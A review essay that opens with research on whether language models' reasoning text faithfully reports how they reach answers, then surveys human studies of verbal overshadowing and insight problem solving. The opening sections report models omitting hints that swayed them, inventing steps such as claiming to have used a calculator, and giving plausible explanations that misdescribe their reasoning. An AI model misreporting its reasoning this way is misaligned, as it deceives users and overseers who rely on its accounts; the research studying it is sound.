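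Models can mention the hint far more often in their reasoning text than in their final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in 0.0% of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. This resembles the difference between what people say during a task and what they say afterwards. But a person may have forgotten the hint by then, whereas a model still has the hint and its own reasoning in its input when it writes the answer. A simpler explanation for the gap is that final answers usually give the solution without explaining how the model reached it.

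These figures come from a keyword search, which can find a mention of the hint but can't show whether the model relied on it. Better methods give conflicting results. *Lie to Me* reports that one automated method rated 69.7% of the cases it examined as faithful, while another rated 82.6%. Their results differed most, by 43 points, for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

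*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its tests on small models, the hint was the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option the model had not chosen before. The paper looked only at cases where the model switched to that option. Suppose the professor's opinion made a model look for facts that support option C, and those facts then led it to choose C. Reasoning text that listed only the facts could all be true even though it left out the professor. Ericsson and Simon make the same allowance for people, quoting the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is reliable only for what it contains, not for what it omits.

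An omission is therefore less serious than an invention, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have used a calculator. The omission still matters to a reader who wants to know why the model chose C, because the model would probably have chosen a different answer without the hint.

### Reasoning about a question it has already answered

Hint tests examine what a model leaves out of its reasoning text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a model had settled on an answer before its text reached one. The study used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and four-option multiple-choice questions.

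They estimated the model's eventual answer at many points in its reasoning text, in three ways. They trained a probe, a small program, to predict the answer from the model's internal lists of numbers. They also cut the text short and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they gave the text so far to a second language model, which judged whether the text already indicated a final answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the second model could find an answer in the text. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change.

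On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved as the text went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how fast the probe and the second model improved, where 0 means the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227 respectively, so its text tracked its internal answer less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did, even on the harder questions.

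On the science questions, then, the answer seems to depend on the reasoning, while on many recall questions the model settles on an answer before writing its reasoning. This happened less in smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, presumably because they knew fewer of the answers.

Even when a probe predicts an answer early, the remaining text may still be useful. DeepSeek-R1 also had to give the output of a line of code in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. In the 38th paragraph of its reasoning, the model turned to the differences between the two versions. The text and the probe's prediction then both moved from the Python 2 answer, which was wrong, to another one.

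Remarks such as "wait" also seem to be related to the model's confidence. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 recall responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Changes of direction, such as reconsidering or backtracking, made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others. But these changes did not reliably happen close to a shift in the probe's prediction, and which came first varied between models and sets of questions. A reader therefore can't take "wait" as a sign that the model changed its mind at that moment.

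### Closest to an explanation

Ericsson and Simon's three levels of verbalisation assume that a person first has a thought and then voices it, finds words for it or explains it. The first level fits reasoning text poorly, because nobody has shown that a model forms a silent sentence before it writes one. The second level seems to fit better, because a model turns internal lists of numbers into words. However, finding words for a thought should not change the answer a person reaches, and writing reasoning text can change many of a model's answers.

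Reasoning text therefore most resembles the third level, explanation. It often gives reasons and considers each option in turn. Models that write out their steps often do better, as did people who had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi. When DeepSeek-R1 went through the meanings of "New World Order", it was more like a person justifying a choice they had already made, which also belongs to the third level.

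The resemblance is limited, because a model can benefit from writing a step without explaining anything. When a model writes "144", having that number in the text can make the next step possible. A person who says "one forty four" is only voicing a number they already have, and Ericsson and Simon expected speaking to have this kind of effect on thinking only when people explain themselves.

Reactivity also matters differently for models. If a model normally writes reasoning text before it answers, the text is part of the process researchers want to observe, so writing it doesn't disturb that process. The text may still describe the process inaccurately.

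### A useful text can be a poor report

A step's usefulness depends on what the model does with it afterwards, so a step can be useful even if it misreports what the model did to produce it. If a model writes "24 × 6 = 144", the number helps with the next step whether the model calculated it, remembered it or guessed it. If the model falsely adds that it used a calculator, the number is just as useful.

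An unmentioned hint could have the same result. *Thought Branches* describes several ways a hint might work. It might change how the model frames the question at the start or how it weighs the evidence at the end, or it might slightly bias one sentence after another. If the bias builds up through the text, the answer depends on the text, even though the text doesn't mention the hint. To find out where a hint acts, researchers can have the model continue many times from different points in its text and count how often it reaches the hinted answer.

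Models can also use their reasoning text and then describe it inaccurately. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on reasoning that conflicts with their intended behaviour and then give explanations that look acceptable. An explanation a user requests afterwards is therefore a separate report, and it may be less accurate than the reasoning text the model used.

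Testing whether a model uses its reasoning text requires a different experiment from testing whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues planted a wrong percentage in a model's reasoning text, and the model's answer changed. This showed that the model had used the number, but not that its original text had described its calculation correctly. To check accuracy, researchers need evidence from outside the text, such as the model's internal states or a hint whose influence they already know.

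A model's description of its own reasoning may be accurate only by chance. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's statement about itself as introspective only if the statement is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They conclude that the model was imitating the way people describe their writing.

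They do accept another case as a minimal form of introspection. An older Gemini model had to estimate whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. It correctly answered that it was low, because its responses had been consistent and not very creative. This wouldn't count as introspection by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, since anyone who read the same responses could have made the same guess.

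Researchers could also apply that standard to reasoning text. They could give a second model only the question and the first model's answer, and have it write a plausible account of the reasoning. They would then compare both texts with what they knew about the first model's reasoning from hints or internal states. If the second model's account matched what they knew just as well, the accuracy of the first model's text would be no evidence that the model had reported its own reasoning, though the text might still have helped it reach the answer.

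## Verbal overshadowing in memory for faces and other perceptions

Although going over a list of names usually helps people remember them, describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, meaning worse performance during or after an attempt to put something into words. A witness who describes a robber's hair and nose to the police might then be less able to pick the robber out of a line-up.

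Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) first reported the effect in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*. In their first experiment, people watched a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Next, half wrote a description of the robber, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at photographs of eight faces, including the robber's. Of the 44 people who had described the robber, 38.6% picked the right face, compared with 63.6% of the 44 who had listed states.

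In another of their experiments, people wrote the description straight after the video and then waited ten minutes before the line-up. Of those who described the robber, 48.6% identified him, compared with 71.1% of the others. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the true difference could have been from less than 1 to 44 percentage points.

### The same robbery in 31 laboratories

Other psychologists often found a smaller effect, or none. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants and found a small but statistically significant harm of about 12 percentage points. This estimate may be too high, because the published studies include more significant results than such small samples should produce, which suggests that some unsuccessful experiments were never published.

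Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories for their *Registered Replication Report*, using the original video and photographs. Their instructions mistakenly put the description straight after the video. After one laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the laboratories ran a second version with the 20-minute wait before the description, as in the first experiment of 1990. The table gives the percentage of people who identified the robber.

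| Order after the video | 1990: described | 1990: did not | 2014: described | 2014: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe, wait, line-up | 48.6 | 71.1 | 51 | 55 |
| Wait, describe, line-up | 38.6 | 63.6 | 38 | 54 |

Describing the robber after the wait lowered correct identification by an average of 16.3 points, and all 22 laboratories found a reduction. Describing him immediately lowered it by an average of only 4.0 points, and ten of the 31 laboratories found slightly better identification among people who had described him. No single laboratory could have established a 4-point effect, but the combined data showed that the average was probably not zero.

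Schooler (2014), who had helped to plan the replication, called it a win–win situation because he had previously endorsed both the effect and the claim that it had shrunk over the years. When the wait came before the description, the effect showed little sign of shrinking, since a 16-point drop in accuracy is well within the uncertainty of the original result.

Changing the order altered both the wait before the description and the wait after it. Some people described the robber immediately and then waited 20 minutes, while the others waited 20 minutes first and had no wait afterwards. Perhaps a description does more harm once the memory has begun to fade, or perhaps the harm is just as great at first but wears off within 20 minutes. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding a group that waits 20 minutes both before and after describing the robber. If the harm in that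 group was still about 16 points, the wait before the description would explain the difference.

Whether the harm from describing a face wears off matters to the police. Witnesses rarely describe a criminal within seconds of the crime, and they rarely see a line-up immediately after giving a description. If the harm does wear off, it should seldom affect real cases.

### How describing a face could do harm

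In *Why do words hurt?*, Chin and Schooler (2008) review three explanations of verbal overshadowing. One, which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally favoured, is that the description interferes with the memory. Someone who writes "thin nose" about a robber with an ordinary nose may later look for a thin nose and choose the wrong person.

In one of the 1990 experiments, describing a face harmed recognition less when people had less time to respond. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino cite this as support for the idea that the visual memory survives alongside the verbal one and competes with it. People who respond quickly may rely on the visual memory before the words come to mind.

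Another explanation is that describing a face changes how people look at the next one, regardless of what they write. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but words are better suited to separate features such as a chin or an eyebrow. After five minutes of listing the robber's features, people may also examine the line-up feature by feature, which is a poor way to recognise a face.

Describing a face may also make people more cautious. Trying to describe a stranger for five minutes may convince them that they remember very little, so they become more likely to say that the robber isn't in the line-up. If he is there, they will be wrong, even if they remember him as well as anyone else.

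Only the interference explanation is a content account of harm, because it makes the harm depend on how the words describe the particular face. The feature-by-feature explanation resembles the computation account in giving the meaning of the words no role, but it attributes the harm to a switch to an unsuitable kind of processing, whereas the computation account concerns how much processing accompanies the words. On the third explanation, the description affects only how sure people need to be before they choose a face.

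### Worse memory or more caution?

The line-ups in the replication always included the robber, so people could fail to identify him through either caution or poor memory. Among those who failed, people who had described him were less likely to pick someone else and more likely to say he wasn't there, which suggests that caution played some part.

In 2004, Clare and Lewandowsky found stronger evidence that describing a face makes people more cautious about choosing one. When the robber was missing from the line-up, people who had described him did better than those who had not, because they more often declined to choose. When everyone had to choose a face, describing him did no harm. But Chin and Schooler point out that other experiments found harm even when people had to choose.

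Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, repeated both versions of the experiment but showed some people a line-up without the robber, so that they could also measure how often people identified an innocent man. In two further experiments, people saw a single photograph, of either the robber or someone else, and had to say whether it was him. The table gives the percentages. For line-ups, the figures for an innocent man are estimates, obtained by dividing all the wrong choices equally among the six faces.

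| Test | Description | Robber, described | Robber, did not | Innocent man, described | Innocent man, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up | Immediate | 52 | 49 | 9 | 11 |
| Line-up | After 20 minutes | 38 | 62 | 7 | 9 |
| Single photograph | Immediate | 57 | 65 | 18 | 29 |
| Single photograph | After 20 minutes | 43 | 68 | 17 | 25 |

People who described the robber identified an innocent man less often in all four experiments, as they should if they had become more cautious. To separate caution from memory, psychologists assume that every face seems familiar to some degree, and that people say "that's him" when the familiarity passes a threshold. For single photographs, the ability to tell the robber from an innocent man is then

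$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the proportion of people who correctly identify the robber, $F$ is the proportion who wrongly identify an innocent man, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A higher threshold lowers both $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

With an immediate description, the percentages in the table give a $d'$ of about 1.09 for people who described the robber and 0.94 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a delayed description, $d'$ was about 0.78 for those who described him and 1.14 for those who didn't. Describing the robber after a delay made people worse at recognising him, while describing him immediately did not. Wilson and colleagues' own analyses, which also used people's confidence ratings, led to the same conclusion for line-ups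 and single photographs.

Caution alone could therefore explain the four-point drop in the replication, but probably not all of the 16-point drop. Even then, very confident witnesses remain fairly reliable. When the description was delayed, highly confident identifications of a suspect were correct 91% of the time among people who had described the robber and 95% among those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

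### Wrong details and wrong faces

If a description harms memory through its content, people who write inaccurate descriptions should make more mistakes. Chin and Schooler list several studies that found no such relationship, including the original study of verbal overshadowing.

Meissner, Brigham and Kelley (2001) tested this by changing how freely people guessed. They showed 240 students a face for ten seconds and later asked them to pick it from six. Of the students who wrote no description, 42% picked the right face. Only 27% did so if they had to fill 25 numbered lines with details about the face, even when they felt they were guessing. The figure was 63% for students told to write only what they were sure of, and 52% for those given ordinary instructions, so describing the face did no measurable harm by itself.

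Students who picked the right face had written an average of 0.15 wrong details, compared with 0.85 for those who picked a wrong one. People who remember a face badly may both describe it badly and fail to recognise it, which could explain this difference. But it can't explain why the students who had to guess did so much worse, because they were chosen at random. Chin and Schooler suggest that having to fill 25 lines might have shaken people's confidence and made them more cautious. However, all the groups were about equally likely to say that the face wasn't there, which counts against this suggestion.

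In a second experiment, some students read a description containing two wrong details, supposedly written by someone else. They identified the right face 30% of the time, compared with 57% for students who neither read nor wrote a description, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the experimenters told students to ignore the description they had read and think only of the original picture, the figure rose to 47%. The same instruction did not help students who had written the false details themselves, perhaps because they could no longer tell the details they had seen from those they had made up.

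The quality of the descriptions may also explain why the order mattered in the replication. Wilson and colleagues found that people who waited 20 minutes used fewer words that could distinguish the robber from the other faces. For example, "cheek" appeared 127 times in immediate descriptions and 89 times in delayed ones. The researchers then gave one description each to 128 students who hadn't seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight faces. Of the students given an immediate description, 14% succeeded, compared with 3% of those given a delayed one. People who rely on their own description would therefore do worse if they wrote it after a delay.

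But the difference comes from about nine successes in one group and two in the other. Guessing would succeed about 13% of the time, so even the immediate descriptions were almost useless on their own. People who wrote them could still pick the robber from a line-up about half the time, so they must have relied mainly on their visual memory. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely less on descriptions they write early, for reasons unrelated to the descriptions' quality.

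### Describing one face and forgetting another

Several experiments have found that describing one thing can impair memory for another that was not described. Dodson, Johnson and Schooler showed people a man's face and a woman's face and had them describe one of the two, which made them worse at recognising the other as well. In an experiment by Westerman and Larsen, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face. Brown and Lloyd-Jones showed people 13 faces and asked them to describe only the last one, and this impaired their memory for the other 12.

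The interference explanation doesn't work here, because a false statement about a car can't mislead anyone about a face. Greater caution, which could spread from one face to another, doesn't fully explain the results either, because Brown and Lloyd-Jones measured it separately and found that people had become worse at telling familiar faces from new ones. These results fit the feature-by-feature explanation best.

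In *Do I Know You?* (2002), Macrae and Lewis produced similar harm without asking for any description. After watching the robbery video, people looked at large letters made up of small ones, such as an S made of little Js. Compared with people who had read an unrelated text, those who named the small letters were later worse at identifying the robber, and those who named the large letters were better. Looking for small parts was enough to cause the harm, but this doesn't establish that describing a face also makes people focus on small parts.

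If the feature-by-feature explanation is right, the harm should also be temporary, because people normally return to seeing things as wholes. Finger and Pezdek found that a delay after the description reduced the harm, and Finger later reduced it by having people listen to music or work on a maze. A false detail should stay in memory longer. In Meissner, Brigham and Kelley's experiment, students who had been made to guess did just as badly after another 30 minutes.

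Describing a face may therefore harm memory both by briefly changing how people look at any face and, when the description is forced, by leaving false details behind. Chin and Schooler likewise expected different mechanisms to matter in different situations. In 2008 they knew of no study showing that a description harms memory for the described item more than for others, as the interference explanation requires. They also noted that researchers had done little to measure the supposed shift directly, for instance by testing whether people notice the small letters more after describing a face.

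### Wine that people can taste but not describe

Psychologists have reported verbal overshadowing for colours, voices and music, as well as insight problems. Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, then either describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in people who drank wine regularly but had no training. Presumably, people who didn't drink wine noticed too little for a description to interfere with, and experts had the words to describe what they noticed.

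The three groups could have differed in other ways, so Melcher and Schooler later trained people to recognise mushrooms. Those who learned by eye did worse after describing a mushroom, while those who learned concepts for describing mushrooms tended to do better. This fits the interference explanation, because a description should mislead people most when they can perceive more than they can say. But people who learned by eye may have learned to see each mushroom as a whole, so switching their attention to separate features hurt them more.

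### Blocking words while people look

All these experiments concern words used after seeing a face. People may also describe a face silently while looking at it, and articulatory suppression, in which they repeat an irrelevant word, can help to test this. In 2006, Wickham and Swift found that when people did so while viewing faces, describing a face afterwards did not impair their memory of it.

Their explanation is that people normally describe a face silently as they look at it, and the later description interferes with the silent one. If suppression prevents the silent description, the later one has nothing to interfere with. Memory for a face would then be partly verbal from the start, even though faces are hard to describe. This explanation doesn't readily account for the experiments on undescribed faces, because describing a car should not interfere with a silent description of a face.

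Suppression may also have weakened the memory itself, leaving less for the later description to damage. In three experiments by Nakabayashi and Burton (2008), people who repeated irrelevant words while learning faces were worse at recognising them later. Tapping did not have this effect, so a second task alone was not the cause. People who described the faces while looking at them did no better or worse than people who simply looked.

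In a fourth experiment, Nakabayashi and Burton had people describe a face after seeing it, and found some evidence of the usual verbal overshadowing effect. The effect of words on memory for faces therefore seems to depend on when people use them. Silently putting a face into words while looking at it may help, perhaps by storing a label such as "looks like my uncle", but describing it afterwards may do harm.

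Suppression may have prevented the harm from a later description in Wickham and Swift's experiment only because it weakened people's memory of the faces. Ruling this out would strengthen the evidence that people silently describe faces while looking at them. An experimenter could show the faces more briefly to another group, without suppression, so that this group recognised them only as well as the suppression group did. If describing the faces later still harmed this group's recognition, weak memory could not explain why a description did no harm after suppression.

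## Whether verbalising impairs insight problem solving

Someone offers a dealer in antique coins a beautiful bronze coin with an emperor's head on one side and the date 544 B.C. on the other. The dealer examines the coin and calls the police. The puzzle is to say why. A solver might wonder about the emperor or the bronze before noticing that nobody in 544 B.C. would have stamped "B.C." on a coin, because they couldn't have known that Christ would be born.

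An insight problem is well within most people's ability, but their first interpretation tends to mislead them, and the answer often comes suddenly after they have been stuck. Describing a face can make it harder to recognise, so Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) asked in *Thoughts Beyond Words* whether talking about an insight problem can make it harder to solve.

### Writing and talking in the middle of a puzzle

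In their first experiment, students had six minutes for each of six insight problems, with a 90-second break after the first two. During the break, one group wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and the other worked on a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6% of the problems, and the crossword group solved 45.8%.

The crossword might have helped by letting people forget a bad approach, so the second experiment added a group with no break. This group solved 51.2% of the problems, the crossword group 47.5% and the group that wrote 37.3%. So the crossword had not helped, and writing had hurt performance, even though it gave people extra time to think about the problem. In the first experiment, though, part of the gap appeared before anyone wrote anything. In the first two minutes, the students who were going to write solved 15.3% of the problems and the crossword group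 21.7%. That difference could be due to chance, but knowing that they would have to report may have changed how people worked, as it seemed to in Russo and colleagues' experiments.

In the third experiment, 40 students worked on six problems, either thinking aloud or in silence. Three were insight problems, including the coin problem and one about a prisoner who escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs, by unravelling it lengthwise and tying the two strands together. The other three were logic problems, such as working out who committed a crime from four suspects' statements. Thinking aloud lowered success on the insight problems but hardly affected the logic problems. The logic problems were at least as hard, so if talking merely used up attention, it should have disrupted them too.

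The fourth experiment, with 80 students, produced the same pattern. Thinking aloud lowered scores by 35 percentage points on the insight problems and by less than two on the logic problems. Some students also got a hint that they might be stuck in one way of seeing the problem and should try another. The hint was meant to help anyone who kept to a failing approach because they were embarrassed to abandon it in front of the experimenter. Among students who got the hint, thinking aloud still lowered scores by 22 points on the insight problems, and it also lowered them by 29 points on the logic problems.

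Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made people treat the logic problems as insight problems and search their memory for something they had missed. They had not predicted this, and the explanation makes their theory harder to test. If harm on a logic problem can mean that people approached it as an insight problem, almost any pattern of harm would fit the theory.

### Hidden restructuring or ordinary search

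Two theories of insight make different predictions about talking. In one riddle, a man dies in a car accident and his injured son goes to hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" People who assume that the doctor is a man get stuck. According to the special-process theory, the idea that doctors can be mothers gradually gains strength outside awareness until it suddenly becomes conscious. The theory holds that people can't report this process, and that talking draws their attention to what they can report, such as their thoughts about the father. Metcalfe and Wiebe found in 1987 that people could tell when they were close to solving an ordinary problem, but not an insight problem.

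On the business-as-usual theory, people solve both kinds of problem by searching in small steps, and failed attempts lead them to change their interpretation. Someone might deliberately go through the riddle word by word, looking for an assumption to question, and arrive at "doctor". They could report each step, so thinking aloud should do no more harm than it does with a logic problem.

But studying the effects of talking can't fully settle which of these theories is right. Schooler and colleagues point out that if insight were completely independent of language, trying to put it into words should matter little. Hidden processes might therefore continue undisturbed while a person talks. And if talking does impair insight, it might do so by interfering with a more ordinary process, such as picturing a shape.

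### Finding words for shapes

Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In 2004 Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg used the candle problem, in which people try to attach a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. People who thought aloud did as well as people who worked in silence. Weisberg later reported the same result for three more insight problems, with 55 people in each group.

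In *Verbalization and problem solving* (2010), Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty suggested that talking might have impaired performance on Schooler and colleagues' insight problems because people had to turn shapes into words. At least two of the three insight problems were largely spatial, while the logic problems were mostly verbal. The instructions also asked people to say aloud anything they read, which could have made them reread the problem and strengthened their first interpretation of it.

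To separate the effect of whether a problem needs insight from the effect of whether it involves shapes, Gilhooly and colleagues gave 80 students 32 problems, with four minutes for each, and had half the students think aloud. The table gives the average percentage solved, excluding a few problems that almost everyone or almost no one solved.

| Type of problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
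| Verbal insight | 65 | 64 |
| Spatial insight | 49 | 42 |
| Verbal non-insight | 54 | 61 |
| Spatial non-insight | 41 | 35 |

Thinking aloud somewhat lowered performance on spatial problems and somewhat raised it on verbal ones. These effects did not reliably differ between insight and non-insight problems. This result is the best evidence that thinking aloud has no special effect on insight, because it comes from far more problems than any of the experiments that found such an effect.

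Gilhooly and colleagues' criticism doesn't fully explain the earlier results, though. A loss of seven points on spatial insight problems is much smaller than the 35 points that Schooler and colleagues found. One of Schooler's three logic problems involved sorting heavy coins from light ones on a balance, and Gilhooly and colleagues classed that problem as spatial, so the mismatch between the two sets of problems was less complete than their criticism suggests.

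### Counting aloud while looking for the answer

If people who work in silence talk themselves into the wrong interpretation, blocking their inner speech should help. Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) tested this in *When distraction helps* with 96 people and three picture problems. In one problem, nine pigs stand in a square pen, and the solver has to add two more square pens so that each pig is alone. The solution requires tilting one of the squares into a diamond. People had seven and a half minutes per problem. One group worked in silence, another thought aloud, a third counted repeatedly from 1 to 7, and a fourth heard a recording of the same counting.

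People who counted or heard counting were more likely to solve the problems than people who worked in silence or thought aloud. By the end, people who thought aloud had solved 56% of the problems, and those who worked in silence had solved 53%. But in the first half of the time, people who thought aloud solved fewer problems than any other group.

Ball and colleagues suggest that time limits could explain the conflicting results. Schooler and colleagues allowed six minutes and found harm, while Fleck and Weisberg allowed ten and found none. But Gilhooly and colleagues allowed only four, which should have made the harm to insight especially clear. Without assuming any special process, Ericsson and Simon's model also predicts that people who verbalise will catch up given more time, because finding words for a picture should slow them down but not change their answers.

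There are also statistical reasons for caution. Ball and colleagues tested for the early harm after noticing it in their graph, so their choice of the halfway point was not independent of the results. They also treated each person's three attempts as independent, which can make a difference between groups look more reliable than it is.

Ball and Stevens (2009), in *Evidence for a Verbally-Based Analytic Component to Insight Problem Solving*, found that suppression had the opposite effect on word problems. Thirty people saw sets of three words, such as "apple", "family" and "house", and had 30 seconds to find a word that goes with all of them (here, "tree"). Out of 12 difficult sets, they solved an average of 8.4 in silence, 7.0 under suppression (repeating the numbers from 1 to 6) and 10.0 while thinking aloud. Out of 12 easy sets, they solved 10.3 in silence, 8.1 under suppression and 8.7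 while thinking aloud.

Someone looking for "tree" has to try out one word after another, so suppression would plausibly get in the way. But there was no tapping condition, so repeating numbers may simply have been distracting. The results for thinking aloud are stranger, because people who talked solved more of the difficult sets than of the easy ones. Ball and Stevens suggest that the easy sets needed so little thought that any extra task would interfere. That could explain why talking made the easy sets harder, but not why people who talked did better on the difficult sets than on the easy ones.

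Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin (2023), in *Insight problem solving is not that special*, included the missing tapping condition. They gave 115 students all four problem types that Gilhooly and colleagues had used. The students worked in silence, while repeatedly counting aloud from 2001 to 2005, or while tapping a pattern on a keyboard with a hand hidden from view. The table gives the average percentage solved.

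| Type of problem | Silent | Counting | Tapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal insight | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| Spatial insight | 39 | 42 | 32 |
| Verbal non-insight | 69 | 40 | 45 |
| Spatial non-insight | 50 | 43 | 43 |

Only the differences in the third row were statistically reliable. Tapping impaired performance there about as much as counting did, so the loss can't be attributed to inner speech in particular. Counting had no reliable effect on either kind of insight problem, which fits neither the benefit that Ball and colleagues found with pictures nor the harm that Ball and Stevens found with words. Performance on spatial problems that needed no insight also did not reliably decline, so resistance to distraction isn't unique to insight problems.

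The students in this experiment seldom followed the textbook sequence of getting stuck and then suddenly seeing the answer. They reported a feeling of insight for 88.5% of the insight problems they solved, but reported being stuck beforehand in only about 8% of those cases. If standard insight problems so rarely produce an impasse, experiments that use them may often be testing ordinary search rather than insight.

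### A deer and a sum

*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reports the largest effects in either direction. Sixty students got an insight problem that Ball and colleagues had also used. Five lines form a deer that faces right, and the solver has to move one line so that the deer looks in another direction. Another 60 students had to work out which digits the letters in a sum stood for. Half of each group had to verbalise as they worked.

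Of the students who worked in silence, 57% solved the deer problem, compared with 13% of those who had to talk. On the sum, talking raised the success rate from 30% to 80%. Each condition had 30 students, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the students who talked also had to explain the procedure they were using, which Ericsson and Simon would expect to change how people think. The benefit with the sum therefore resembles the benefit of giving reasons for moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and is weak evidence about the effect of plain thinking aloud. The harm with the deer may also depend on having to explain, since it is hard to explain a procedure for seeing a drawing differently. Students could also give up, and those who found nothing to explain may have done so sooner.

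With only one problem of each kind, the effect of insight again cannot be separated from the effect of shapes, because the deer problem is a drawing and the sum consists of symbols. Ball and colleagues had found no reliable difference between their four groups on the deer problem.

Macchi and colleagues propose, unlike either of the two theories, that insight depends on a process that is both unconscious and analytic, and that forced talking uses up the mental resources this process needs. This would explain why counting from 1 to 7, which takes little effort, did not do the same harm. In earlier work by Macchi and Bagassi, voluntary talking did no harm. The proposal would be more convincing if a demanding task without words disrupted work on the deer problem as badly, since the cause would then be effort rather than language.

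### Remembering the wrong story

Talking can also disrupt a task made up entirely of stories, so turning shapes into words can't explain every case of harm. Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the Surface*, had students read 16 short stories and later decide whether each of eight new ones was analogous to a story they had read. In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter, who gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. A second story, about an eagle and a sportsman, has similar characters but ends with the sportsman killing the eagle. In a third, a country sells computers to a hostile neighbour, which promises never to attack it again. The third story is the true analogy to the first, although its characters are different.

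In the first experiment, with 32 students, those who thought aloud picked an average of 4.4 stories that were similar only on the surface, compared with 1.1 for those who worked in silence. True analogies made up 20% of the talkers' picks and 53% of the silent group's. The talkers picked more stories overall, so they may just have been less strict about what counted as an analogy.

A second experiment, with another 32 students, asked everyone whether they had a specific reason for each choice, to encourage them to be stricter. The two groups then picked similar numbers of stories, but the talkers still found fewer true analogies and more false ones. Lane and Schooler think this happens because a hawk or an arrow is easier to mention than the pattern of events, and so more likely to bring another story to mind. The groups were small and differed in vocabulary, and the analysis could correct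 for that difference only statistically. Still, the result fits the content account well, since what people found easy to say seems to have influenced what they remembered.

### When solvers can name the trick

People may find it easier to talk about an insight once they have had it. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026), Nasvytis and Fan recorded 189 people thinking aloud as they tried to correct false matchstick equations by moving one stick in each. For example, moving a stick from the seven to the six in VI = VII + I gives VII = VI + I. For one group, all five equations needed the same kind of move, and for the other, each needed a different kind.

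The first group's estimated success rate rose from 32% on the first equation to 75% on the fifth, while the second group's stayed between 32% and 39%. After their first success, people in the first group more often named the kind of problem or mentioned having seen it before. Such remarks rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of what they said, but remained very rare in the second group.

In both groups, people talked for a larger share of the time on the first equation they solved than on the ones they had failed before it, and they considered about two fewer possible moves. But a trial ended when the equation was solved, while failed trials ran for the full four minutes, which left more time both for silence and for trying out moves. Everyone thought aloud, so the experiment also can't show whether talking helped or hindered them. Its more useful finding is that some people could say what kind of trick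 they were using once it had worked, though they may still have been unable to say how they first found it.

### What survives the conflict

These results suggest that having to talk can hold people back when they need to see a shape differently, but they don't support a general rule that talking impairs insight. The loss is sometimes small or temporary, and may be larger when people also have to explain themselves. The evidence that blocking inner speech helps is weaker, because it comes mainly from one experiment with three picture problems, and the benefit did not appear in a later experiment with a tapping condition.

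The computation account does not easily explain why the students in Pittsburgh who spent an extra minute and a half writing about each problem solved fewer of them. Talking may strengthen whatever interpretation a person already has. That would help with a sum, where the obvious interpretation is correct, and do harm with the deer puzzle, where it has to change. But people also have to abandon their first interpretation in verbal insight problems, and Gilhooly and colleagues found almost no difference between talking and silence on those. An experimenter could test the idea with a verbal riddle and a picture puzzle that are equally hard in silence, asking some people to think aloud and others to explain each step.

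## Tests of verbal overshadowing in models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether reasoning text harms models on tasks where talking or deliberating makes people perform worse. They adapted six human experiments that had shown this effect, and models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. In three of the six, reasoning text lowered most models' performance.

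### Strings that follow hidden rules

In one of these tasks, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. They do this fairly well without being able to state the rules. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people who had to verbalise did worse.

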